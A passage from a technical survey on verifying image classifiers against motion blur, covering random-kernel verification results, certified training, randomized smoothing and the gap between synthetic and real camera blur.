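The counts for fixed angles show little sign of such gaps. From 0° to 90° in steps of 15°, α,β-CROWN found 73, 85, 93, 105, 88, 73 and 81 counterexamples, with no sudden jump between neighbouring angles. Particular images could still fail only at an untested angle such as 20°. Running the one-parameter kernel at that angle would check this.

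### Random kernels

The last experiment uses kernels with random weights instead of motion blur. The kernels come in three groups, called domains, and 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the entries can vary. The table sums α,β-CROWN's results over the three domains, with 900 instances per row.

| Entries that vary | Robust | Non-robust | Timed out | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 367 | 272 | 261 | 40.8 to 69.8% |
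| 50% | 289 | 213 | 398 | 32.1 to 76.3% |
| 100% | 228 | 173 | 499 | 25.3 to 80.8% |

As more entries vary, timeouts nearly double and the number of proofs falls, as expected, but the number of counterexamples falls too. If every row uses the same images and starting kernels, and each larger set contains the smaller ones, a counterexample found with 20 per cent of entries varying is also a counterexample with 100 per cent. At least 272 instances in the last row would then be non-robust, and α,β-CROWN would have missed at least 99 of them. The count of counterexamples can therefore be low because the search ran out of time.

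The other two verifiers hardly help. With all entries varying, NeuralSAT found 174 counterexamples and Venus 173, almost the same as α,β-CROWN, and each left more than 500 instances undecided. The three tools probably settle the same easy cases, so their close agreement does little to confirm the results. When all entries vary, anywhere from a quarter to four fifths of the instances could be robust.

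## Can networks be built to carry guarantees against blur?

Most of the networks in these comparisons come from benchmarks built around pixel noise, but a developer who expects camera shake can prepare a network for blur. Certified training shapes the network so that a verifier can prove more about it. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many altered copies of each picture and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the vote. Adding blurred pictures to the training data is simpler but gives no guarantee by itself.

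### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that rises as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other's. To train for robustness, a developer replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss anywhere in that image's perturbation set.

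Finding that highest loss exactly is as hard as verification, so developers approximate it, and Kaulen and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. Adversarial training searches the set for a damaging image and uses the loss on that image. The result can be too low, because the search may miss a worse image. Certified training uses bound propagation to find the lowest margins that the network could have, and computes the loss from those. The result can be too high, because the bounds may be loose. The true value lies in between:

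loss on the worst image found ≤ highest loss in the set ≤ loss computed from the bounds.

The dot classifier from the earlier example shows what this changes. Suppose its margin on a row of three pixels is

m = centre − w × left − 0.2,

where training can adjust the weight w. (Earlier, w was 1.) When horizontal blur of size 3 and strength z acts on the row (0, 0.9, 0), the margin becomes 0.7 − (0.6 + 0.3w)z. On the sharp image, where z = 0, the margin is 0.7 for every w, so ordinary training on this image has no reason to change the weight. At full blur the margin is 0.1 − 0.3w. Training on the worst case therefore lowers w, and once w falls below 1/3 the classifier is provably robust at every strength.

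### The interval formula

The best current methods compute their bounds with interval bound propagation, which tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b, it is convenient to describe each input range by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width. The output ranges then have

centre = Wc + b and radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the grid of weights with all minus signs removed. A ReLU replaces the two ends of each range with zero if they are negative. Bounding an image this way takes little more work than classifying it a couple of times, so a developer can afford it at every training step. Kaulen and colleagues find it surprising that such loose bounds give the best results.

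*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies this kind of training to blur, motivated by cameras that shake during use. The interval formula can apply, for example, to the blur layer that Brückner and Lomuscio place in front of a classifier. If the blur strength z runs from 0 to 1, its range has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, and the formula turns this into a range for every pixel.

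Combining the blur layer with the classifier's first layer before computing ranges can make the ranges narrower. In the row of three pixels, the blur layer has the weights (0.3, −0.6, 0.3). For a neuron that adds the pixels, treating the layers separately gives a radius of (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.6, which produces the range from 0.3 to 1.5 found earlier. Both layers are linear, so their weights can be multiplied together first. The combined weight is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0, and the range shrinks to the single correct value, 0.9. Ranges still widen in later layers. Splitting z into a few pieces during training would narrow them again, but each piece would need its own bounding pass.

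### The cost in clean accuracy

Lowering w to 7/9 or below makes the classifier wrongly find a dot in an evenly bright row, (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). With the threshold fixed at 0.2, no weight gives both the right answer on this row and robustness to full blur on the other. A larger network might manage both, but the same conflict appears in practice. Kaulen and colleagues report that networks from certified training generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 93 per cent of clean test images correctly, against 83.5 per cent for the network from the 2026 competition that was trained for verifiability. The two networks also differ in design, so the gap of nearly ten points is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by training for verifiability.

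Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. An early method minimises

κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (loss computed from the bounds),

and lowers κ (kappa) from 1 to 0 during training while the perturbation set grows to its full size. Two newer methods bring in adversarial examples. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the loss from the bounds. SABR finds a damaging image by attack and computes bounds only for a small box around it. Those bounds no longer cover the whole perturbation set, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

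These settings make it hard to say which method is best. Suppose one method reaches 80 per cent clean and 60 per cent certified accuracy, and another reaches 76 and 63. Neither is better on both measures, and a different setting might have reversed their order on either one. Most publications report only one setting for each method, often with no explanation of how it was chosen. Kaulen and colleagues search for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which one accuracy can't rise without the other falling. They found settings that beat many earlier results for the same methods on both measures, which shows that those results were poorly tuned. Recent progress also looked smaller than publications had suggested, especially for large perturbations. SABR tended to do best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy mattered more.

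Their experiments used pixel noise, but the warning applies even more to blur, because a blur result also depends on the kernel size, direction and maximum strength. For example, a robust share of 80 per cent at full strength after certified training would be a large improvement at size 9, where the networks that Brückner and Lomuscio tested reached 42 per cent, but no improvement at size 3, where they already reached 84 per cent. The result also depends on whether "robust accuracy" counts images proved robust or images that merely survived an attack.

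### A guarantee from a vote

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. The simplest version adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

If the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve of standard deviation σ (sigma), and the winning class has a true vote share of p, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every image within a distance

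R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here is the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, such as 0.5 into 0 and 0.841 into 1. The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by d/σ, and the class keeps its majority as long as the result is above zero.

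Because p is defined over infinitely many noisy copies, it has to be estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives a typical set-up for CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25. The procedure picks the leading class from 100 noisy copies, then uses 10,000 more to compute a lower limit for that class's share, p, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The formula uses this limit in place of p. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

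Certifying a distance of 0.25 requires a true share of at least 84.1 per cent, which means about 8,530 of the 10,000 votes after allowing for sampling error. The sample size also caps the distance that can be certified. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on the true share is 99.93 per cent and R is 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to 0.95.

### What "99.9 per cent confidence" means

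The remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate for the smoothed classifier. A correct certificate covers every image within the distance, so the 0.1 per cent is not the share of blurred or noisy images that the classifier may get wrong. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

Requiring slightly more votes greatly reduces the error rate of a probabilistic guarantee. This weakens the argument in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* that the possibility of false certificates makes such guarantees insufficient where safety is critical. Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten million raises the votes needed for a distance of 0.25 only from about 8,530 to about 8,600, and would leave at most a 0.1 per cent chance of even one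 false certificate in the whole test set. Deterministic verifiers also make mistakes, and nobody can state the probability of those in advance.

### Why Gaussian blur fits and motion blur does not

Adding noise to individual pixels is a poor way to certify blur. If full motion blur typically changes each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph by 0.05, it moves the image a distance of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. A certified distance of 0.25 would then cover blur only up to a strength of 0.09, and even the cap of 0.80 would cover it only up to 0.29.

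A better approach randomises the blur itself. This works best when two blurs in a row amount to a single, larger blur of the same kind. Gaussian blur has this property, because blurring with a bell curve of variance a (the square of its standard deviation) and then with one of variance b gives the same picture as blurring once with variance a + b.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let the smoothed classifier blur each picture by a random variance t before classifying it, where t follows an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λt). Small values of t are the most common, and the average is 1/λ. If the picture already has blur of variance a, the total follows the same curve moved up by a. For totals of at least a, the new density is exactly e^(λa) times the old one, and smaller totals no longer occur. The probability of a wrong answer was 1 − p on the sharp image, so it can be at most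 e^(λa) × (1 − p) on the blurred one. The correct class keeps its majority while this is below one half, which means for every

a < (1/λ) × ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With an average variance of 4 and a vote share of 95 per cent, the limit is 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2. The guarantee therefore covers every Gaussian blur with a standard deviation up to 3 pixels. (The rule for adding variances is exact for ideal bell curves. Software cuts the curve off and samples it on a pixel grid, so a strict proof has to allow for a small error.)

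Straight, even motion blur lacks this property. Smearing a picture twice with the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives

(1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9, 1/9),

which peaks in the middle, whereas a five-pixel motion blur has five equal weights. Blending with the sharp image does not help, because two blends in a row still contain some of this peaked kernel. If the two smears run in different directions, the light spreads over an area instead of a line. The argument above therefore fails at its first step, since a blurred picture with more random blur is no longer a member of the original family.

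The proof would hold again for a blur whose weights follow a bell curve along a fixed line, because its variances also add. But this blur would describe a camera that spends most of the exposure near the middle of its path, rather than one moving at constant speed.

Rotation has a milder version of the problem. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 should equal one turn by 15, but each turn averages neighbouring pixels, so the results differ slightly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) bounds this difference and includes it in the guarantee. To keep the difference small, the method blackens the corners of each picture and applies Gaussian blur. This blur is a preparatory step, not a corruption that the certificate covers. Without it, the certification rate of one version of the method fell to 0.11.

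Smoothing can also randomise the camera's position. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the scene. These shifts change the viewpoint and do not blur the image.

### Scale and running cost

| | Certified training and a verifier | Randomized smoothing | Training on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
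| Guarantee | Proof | Proof with a stated chance of error | None |
| What it covers | The network itself | The vote | – |
| Checking one image | One bounding pass, or a search that can take minutes | About 10,000 runs of the network | One run per blurred picture |
| Classifying one picture in use | One run | 100 runs or more | One run |
| Main limit | Size of the network | Type of corruption | Blurs that nobody tested |

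Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks far too large for a verifier, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* includes experiments on ImageNet. But even after certification, the smoothed network must take a vote over many altered copies of each picture. With 100 copies per vote, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would require 3,000 runs of the network each second. Smoothing over camera positions takes even more computation, because each copy requires a new projection of the three-dimensional scene. *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations* avoids these projections by smoothing over pixel positions in the flat image.

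Certified training, by contrast, takes longer than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images, but the finished network runs at its normal speed. It also lets the verifier handle uniform motion blur directly, whether or not applying two such blurs in succession produces another uniform blur.

### Training on blurred pictures

Training on blurred images is an easier option for developers who need better accuracy but don't need a proof. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took networks trained on sharp photographs and continued their training with blurred ones added. The networks regained much of the accuracy they had lost to blur. The improvement also carried over to some extent between different types and degrees of blur, which matters because developers rarely know exactly how a camera will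 move.

Training on a small share of blurred images may be enough to make a network more robust to blur. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and blurred between 0 and 100 per cent of them. They used Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 pixels and repeated each experiment ten times. On a test set in which every image was blurred, blurring 5 per cent of the training images (2,250) achieved most of the reduction in loss, and blurring more added little. Loss on clean images tended to rise with the share of blurred training images, especially at the strongest blur, but the effect was minimal at a share of 10 per cent.

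Each test used the same kind of blur as the training, so the experiment does not show how these networks would perform on images smeared in one direction.

A verifier can supply the missing guarantee after training. This is more promising for motion blur than for pixel noise, because Brückner and Lomuscio's verifier settled every one-parameter query on networks not trained with its bounds in mind. Certified shares were low at size 9 because there were many real counterexamples, and training on blurred pictures may remove many of those. With blur strength as the only unknown, a developer can also try 20 strengths for each training image and train on the most damaging one, which should come close to the true worst case without any bounds.

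Certified training for blur therefore has to outperform this less compute-intensive combination. The case for it is strongest on large networks and on kernels with several unknowns, where verifiers still run out of time. A fair test would train the same network both ways, verify both with the same kernels and time limit, and compare their full trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

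## How does verified blur differ from the blur of a real camera?

Every guarantee described so far, whether from a verifier or from a vote, applies to pictures that a formula produces. A camera makes blur in another way, by adding up the light that reaches its sensor while the shutter is open. *Deep Image Deblurring* (2022), a survey of methods for removing blur, describes the result as an integral of sharp images over the exposure time T:

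blurred image = (1/T) × ∫ S(t) dt, for t from 0 to T.

Here S(t) is the sharp image that falls on the sensor at moment t.

A single kernel reproduces this integral exactly if every point of the scene follows the same path across the sensor. S(t) is then one sharp image shifted by a changing amount, and each kernel weight is the fraction of the exposure that the image spent at one shift. The equal weights in Brückner and Lomuscio's kernels therefore describe motion in a straight line at constant speed.

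The blur formula also leaves out what a camera does to the picture after the light arrives. As *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (Rim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes, pixels that receive too much light reach a maximum value, the electronics add noise, and the camera's software corrects the colours and applies a nonlinear brightness curve.

### Paths, depth and moving objects

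A hand-held camera rarely moves in a straight line. In *Recording and playback of camera shake*, Köhler, Hirsch and colleagues (2012) built a test set of 48 blurred pictures from 4 sharp images and 12 real camera paths. A verifier can handle a curved blur kernel as easily as a straight one, but an engineer doesn't know the camera's path in advance.

Depth is harder to include. When a camera moves sideways, near objects smear further than distant ones, because the shift on the sensor is proportional to the camera's movement divided by the object's distance. *Real-World Blur Dataset for Learning and Benchmarking Deblurring Algorithms* (Rim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a rig with two cameras 8.22 millimetres apart, which shifts objects more than 7.8 metres away by less than four pixels between the two full-resolution images. A single camera that moved the same distance sideways during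 an exposure would smear those objects by the same amount, and an object at half the distance would smear twice as far. If the camera only turns on the spot, the smear doesn't depend on distance.

Moving objects also break the assumption of a single path. *Real-world Video Deblurring* (2021) shows a blurred car against a sharp background and a sharp car against a blurred background, which happens when the camera follows the car. Near the edge of a moving car, a pixel records the car for part of the exposure and the street for the rest. Some of that street is hidden behind the car in the sharp photograph, so it can't be recovered from that photograph alone.

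For static scenes, one kernel for the whole picture may be a fair approximation. Rim, Lee and colleagues divided each blurred picture in their dataset, RealBlur, into four quarters and estimated a kernel for each. After they aligned the sharp and blurred pictures, the kernels' centres of mass were on average only 0.81 pixels off centre, in pictures of 680 × 773 pixels. But kernels with similar centres of mass can still differ in length, because a 5-pixel smear and a 25-pixel smear can have the same centre. The researchers also saw that streaks of light had different shapes in different parts of a picture.

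Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If each row collects light for 10 milliseconds and the bottom row starts 20 milliseconds after the top one, the two rows record separate parts of the movement. Each row then needs its own blur kernel, and upright objects can appear slanted.

### Highlights, the tone curve and noise

A sensor pixel can record light only up to a maximum, which is stored as the value 1. A street lamp ten times brighter than that maximum, filling one pixel, is therefore recorded as 1 in a sharp photograph. If the camera moves during the exposure and spreads the lamp's light evenly over nine pixels, each receives 10/9 of the maximum, so all nine are recorded as 1 and the lamp leaves a solid white streak. Blurring the sharp photograph afterwards would instead spread the value 1 over nine pixels, giving each about 0.11 and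 leaving a faint grey line.

Such highlights are common. In a test set of 3,360 blurred outdoor photographs, Rim, Kim and colleagues counted 1,626 in which a saturated light source affected more than 1,000 pixels. That threshold is low for pictures of 2.3 million pixels, but even a small streak can cross an important object.

The ceiling itself is easy to verify, because limiting a value x to 1 takes a single ReLU: 1 − max(0, 1 − x). What's missing is the lamp's true brightness, because the sharp photograph stores the same 1 for a lamp twice as bright as the ceiling and for one two hundred times as bright. Rim, Kim and colleagues fill the gap with a guess:

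blurred picture with highlights = (B + αM), limited to the range 0 to 1.

In the expression B + αM, B is the ordinary blurred picture, M records how much of the exposure each pixel spent under a saturated point, and α is a random number between 0.25 and 1.75. For a fixed blur, the expression is linear in α, so a verifier could treat α as the unknown and check its whole range at once.

The tone curve matters for every picture. Before storing a picture, a camera brightens the dark tones, roughly by raising the amount of light, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. Real blur averages the light before this step, whereas the verified formula averages the finished pixel values. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) therefore concludes that blur computed from finished pictures does not correspond to real blur.

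In the earlier example, full blur of size 3 turns the finished values (0, 0.9, 0) into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). A camera would divide the light by three and then apply the curve, giving (0.55, 0.55, 0.55). The toy classifier reports a dot if the centre exceeds the left pixel by more than 0.2. It fails at a strength of 0.78 under the formula, but at about 0.72 if the same blending acts on the light. A certificate for strengths up to 0.75, though correct for the formula, would therefore include camera blur that makes the classifier fail.

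This error seems repairable. If a and b are the amounts of light at one pixel in the sharp and fully blurred pictures, the finished value is

((1 − z)a + zb)^(1/2.2).

This is a concave function of z, so the straight line between its endpoints is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. The encoding would no longer be exact, but z would still be the only unknown, and the bounds would tighten as the verifier splits the range of z.

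Noise, by contrast, is simple to describe but hard to verify. It enters after the light has spread, so a real blurred photograph has as much noise as a sharp one of the same brightness. Synthetic blur is too clean because it averages the noise along with the picture, and averaging nine pixels reduces independent noise to a third. The noise model that Rim, Kim and colleagues fitted to their camera gives a mid-grey pixel a typical error of 0.007, or just under two of 255 brightness levels. That is small, but each pixel has its own error, so including noise in the perturbation set brings back thousands of unknowns.

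### What pairs of real photographs show

Researchers who develop deblurring software need sharp and blurred images of the same scene. They point two cameras through a beam splitter, a partly reflecting sheet of glass that gives both the same view, and set one to a long exposure and the other to a short one. *BASED* (2023) used this arrangement to film moving objects, and *Real-world Video Deblurring* used it for a video collection called BSD. The RSBlur dataset, by Rim, Kim and colleagues, also includes several short exposures taken during each long one.

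| Dataset | Long exposure | Short exposure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealBlur | 500 ms | 12.5 ms | 4,556 pairs from 232 static, dimly lit scenes |
| BSD | 8, 16 or 24 ms | 1, 2 or 3 ms | 33,000 video frames |
| RSBlur | 100 ms | Nine of 5 ms each | 13,358 blurred pictures of 697 outdoor scenes |
| *BASED* | 100 ms | 5 ms | 23 videos of objects that swing, fall, roll or turn |

The long exposures range from 8 to 500 milliseconds, so the same steady movement would leave a smear about 60 times as long in one dataset as in another. None of the datasets represents cameras in general. For example, according to *SloMoDeblur* (2025), RealBlur's pictures don't reflect how smartphones behave.

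Rim, Kim and colleagues used RSBlur to measure which omissions from synthetic blur matter. They trained the same deblurring network on several kinds of synthetic blur and tested each version on real blurred photographs. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error) for pixel values between 0 and 1. A gain of 3 dB halves the mean squared error.

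| Blur in the training pictures | All test photographs | Those with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average of finished sharp pictures | 30.12 | 28.67 |
| Average of light, then tone curve | 30.90 | 29.60 |
| The same, with in-between frames and simple noise | 31.77 | 30.28 |
| The same, with synthetic highlights | 31.83 | 30.47 |
| The same, with realistic noise and camera processing | 32.06 | 30.74 |
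| Real blur | 32.53 | 31.20 |

The simplest method scores 2.41 dB lower than real blur, which corresponds to 74 per cent more squared error. The full imitation scores 0.47 dB lower, or 11 per cent more squared error. The nine short exposures cover only 45 of the 100 milliseconds, so averaging them leaves gaps in the smear, and software has to generate the frames in between. Noise had a surprisingly large effect. Adding the generated frames without noise lowered the score from 30.90 to 30.20 dB, because averaging more frames also removed more of the noise. Adding noise back raised it by 1.57 dB.

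A second experiment tests the use of a single kernel. From the same sharp video frames, Rim, Kim and colleagues made one training set by averaging successive frames and another by applying random kernels to single frames. Both sets had the same tone curve, simple noise and synthetic highlights. The kernels did better on RealBlur, which has static scenes (30.40 against 29.95 dB), while averaging did better on BSD, which includes moving cars (31.41 against 30.31 dB). These results are consistent with a single kernel suiting camera shake but not moving objects, although the random kernels may also have matched RealBlur's long exposures better.

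Training on kernel-based pictures that also imitated the noise and processing of RealBlur's camera raised the score on RealBlur to 30.75 dB, compared with 30.79 dB for training on real RealBlur pictures. So for shake in static scenes, most of what verified blur leaves out seems to be the camera's noise and processing rather than anything in the kernel. These networks restore pictures instead of classifying them, so the scores don't measure how many extra mistakes a classifier would make.

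### How long is nine pixels?

A 9-pixel kernel spans 28 per cent of the width of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.5 per cent of a 1,920-pixel-wide camera frame. An engineer comparing the two has to know how the network's input was cut from the frame.

A camera that sees 60 degrees across 1,920 pixels has about 32 pixels per degree. If it turns at 10 degrees per second, a 100-millisecond exposure smears the image over 32 pixels, and an 8-millisecond exposure smears it over fewer than 3. Shrinking the whole frame to 32 pixels wide reduces the longer smear to about half a pixel. At that size, a 9-pixel blur kernel corresponds to the camera turning 17 degrees during one exposure, which would be extreme.

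A traffic-sign reader more often receives a small piece of the frame. If a sign fills 64 pixels and the software shrinks it to 32, the 32-pixel smear becomes 16 pixels, longer than any kernel that Brückner and Lomuscio tested. The same kernel can therefore be far too severe for one system and too mild for another. The conversion is

kernel size ≈ smear in the frame × (width of the network's input / width of the piece cut from the frame).

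### Camera movement over a flat scene

One way to get closer to a real camera is to verify its movement through space. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for flat scenes such as road markings, signs and runways. When a camera moves, the picture of a flat surface changes by a homography, which sends the point (u, v) to a new horizontal position

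(h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉).

The vertical position has a similar formula with the same denominator. The division produces perspective by making more distant parts of the surface look smaller. The camera's position and angle determine the nine numbers. As in Batten and colleagues' method for rotation, each pixel traces a curve as the camera moves, and the verifier encloses that curve between straight-line bounds.

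The method was tested with the verifier Venus on 100 images from each of three collections, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images on which Venus proved the network robust.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting sideways, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Tilting up or down, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Turning, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
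| Moving forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Moving sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Changing height, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The networks are most robust to sideways tilts and sideways movement. Under the method's assumptions, these motions rotate and shear the flat image, and developers often include such changes in training. The values in degrees and metres are partly a convention here, because a handwritten digit has no associated camera and Durand and colleagues had to choose a focal length.

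As a practical case, Durand and colleagues tested a network that classifies whether a runway is visible in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. The verifier certified 16 per cent of the test images for shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in less than 2 milliseconds, so the certified movements are small for this task. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, and Durand and colleagues suggest robust training as the next step.

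These low figures may understate the networks' robustness. On the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 queries timed out. As with the approximate sets for shear, some counterexamples may also be pictures that no viewpoint produces, and narrower intervals would reduce their number. A turning camera also brings in scenery at the edges that the original photograph doesn't show. Filling that gap with mirrored content instead of black raised the CIFAR-10 share for turns of up to 2.5 degrees from 34 to 42 per cent.

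Durand and colleagues present these certificates as proofs about changes of viewpoint, where each picture in the range is sharp, but the certificates also cover some motion blur. Motion blur is an average of the views that the camera passes through. The straight-line bounds enclose all the views in a convex region, so the average of any pictures in the region also lies in it. If the verifier proves the whole region robust for turns of up to 5 degrees, it has also covered the blur from any turn within those 5 degrees, at any speed.

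This has two limits. The average has to use finished pixel values, so the tone curve is again missing. And if the verifier encloses each interval of angles separately, the proof covers only blur that stays within one interval, so narrower intervals increase precision but cover less blur.

### Rooms with depth

Most scenes have depth, which MetaRoom, a benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), represents with dense point clouds, or three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes. Software projects the points onto the picture for all camera positions within a small range and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must then prove that a network with four or six layers recognises the same object for every combination of pixel values within those ranges.

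The permitted movement is only a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The runway test allowed shifts ten thousand times as large. The movement is probably kept this small because giving each pixel a separate range discards the connection between neighbouring pixels, as in Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's method for blur, so allowing more movement adds more impossible images to the set.

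Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by sampling real projections, as Hu, Liu and colleagues did for shifts of up to 10 centimetres. Durand and colleagues point out that this line of work still needs a point cloud of the scene. A household robot could use one if someone has scanned the room, but a car on an unfamiliar road would have no point cloud to use.

### Imitating a real sensor

Refaeli and colleagues verified the wildfire detector together with a network that imitates the sensor manufacturer's blur function. This is optical blur, not motion blur. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over 5 × 5 pixels. Manufacturing differences make this spread vary between sensors.

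The imitating network has four inputs, three hidden layers and 25 outputs, one for each pixel in the patch. It has 18,521 parameters and is a fifth of the size of the detector that follows it. A fixed layer inserts the patch into a recorded background, and α,β-CROWN verifies both networks and this layer together.

Finding a counterexample took 43.5 seconds on average, and completing a proof took 8,014 seconds. The published average over all queries, 2,188 seconds, is misleading because it counts the 1,251 queries that timed out as taking no time. Counting each of them at the full four-hour limit raises the average to about 11,100 seconds.

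A proof about this chain applies to the imitation. It carries over to the manufacturer's function only if the two never differ by enough to push the score below the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues call the difference negligible because it stayed below the sensor's noise on held-out settings. That supports the imitation's accuracy at typical settings, but it leaves the settings between those tested unchecked. Even an error smaller than the noise can push the score below the threshold if the score is already close to it.

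A proven limit on the error would close the gap. Suppose the imitation is never wrong by more than 0.01 in any of the 25 pixels, and a change of 1 in any one pixel moves the detector's score by at most 0.4. The error can then move the score by at most

25 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.1.

If the verifier proves that the score stays at least 0.1 above the threshold, the guarantee also holds for the manufacturer's function. Alternatively, the query could let each pixel in the patch vary by the proven error, but this would raise the number of unknowns from 4 to 29, and the verifier already runs out of time on most queries.

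A counterexample is easier to check because an engineer can put its four settings into the manufacturer's function and run the detector on the result.

### Learning the set from photographs

Few developers have a validated function for the effect they worry about, but they may have pairs of photographs. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), by Wong and Kolter, uses such pairs to learn the perturbation set itself. A generator g receives an image a and a short list of numbers u, and it returns an altered version of a. The training pairs teach it which alterations occur. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce while u stays within a chosen distance r of zero:

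S(a) = { g(a, u) : ‖u‖ ≤ r }.

Wong and Kolter learned perturbation sets for spatial shifts, common image corruptions and lighting changes, and used them to train classifiers with certified robustness. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to verification by placing a trained generator in front of the classifier and verifying the two together. Pairs of sharp and blurred images from RealBlur or RSBlur could be used to train a generator for motion blur. The generator could learn the streaks from highlights, the tone curve and the effects of depth without a formula for them.

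The proof then depends on how accurately the generator imitates real blur. The certificate doesn't cover real blur that the generator cannot produce, and if the generator produces pictures that no camera would take, the verifier may report failures that never occur. Developers can measure how much real blur the generator misses by taking real blurred photographs that it was not trained on and searching for the u that best reproduces each one. If 5 photographs in 100 had no good match, a certificate would leave out roughly 5% of similar blur. The matches for the other 95 would still be approximate, which raises the same question about error as the wildfire detector's imitation.

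Wong and Kolter define measures of how well a learned set represents the data, and they prove that a common type of generator, the conditional variational autoencoder, satisfies them. But these measures apply to data like the training pairs, and blur differs between cameras. A deblurring network trained on the RealBlur dataset scored 30.79 dB on RealBlur and 29.67 dB on the BSD dataset, while a network trained on BSD scored 33.35 dB on BSD. Rim, Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to differences in camera settings and processing. For the same reason, a generator fitted to one camera could misrepresent the blur of another.

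Another option is to state a probability instead of claiming that the set contains every real picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* for a robot arm whose fixed camera may drift slightly out of position. Passing a set of pictures through the robot's large vision network would give bounds too loose to be useful, so they measure how much camera shifts change a short summary of that network's output and bound only the small network that turns this summary into movements. Training then tightens those bounds.

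The final guarantee comes from a separate sample. Huang and colleagues run the robot's network with n random camera positions, record the largest change in its commanded movements each time, and sort the results. With n = 99 and a target of 95 per cent, the limit is the 95th smallest change. For a new starting situation and camera position drawn at random in the same way, the change stays within this limit with probability at least 95 per cent. Because the calculation uses the complete system, including the vision network, the guarantee holds even if the bounds are inaccurate, provided that the cameras in use drift in the way the random positions simulate.

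## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions predict robustness to real ones?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of many networks on both synthetic and real blur to test, without any proofs, whether those that cope well with one also cope well with the other. A network's average score over many synthetic corruptions is a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs in general, but its score on synthetic blur is a fairly good guide to how it ranks on real blurry photographs.

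### Subtracting what clean accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest comparison, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. Some conditions were synthetic, including 38 types of corruption. Others were natural distribution shifts, meaning sets of unmodified photographs that differ from those in the original test set. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs gathered by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet.

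Accurate networks tend to do well on every test, which makes raw scores misleading. Suppose network A falls from 80 per cent on the original test to 75 on the shifted one, while network B falls from 90 to 76. B still has the higher score, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the original test).

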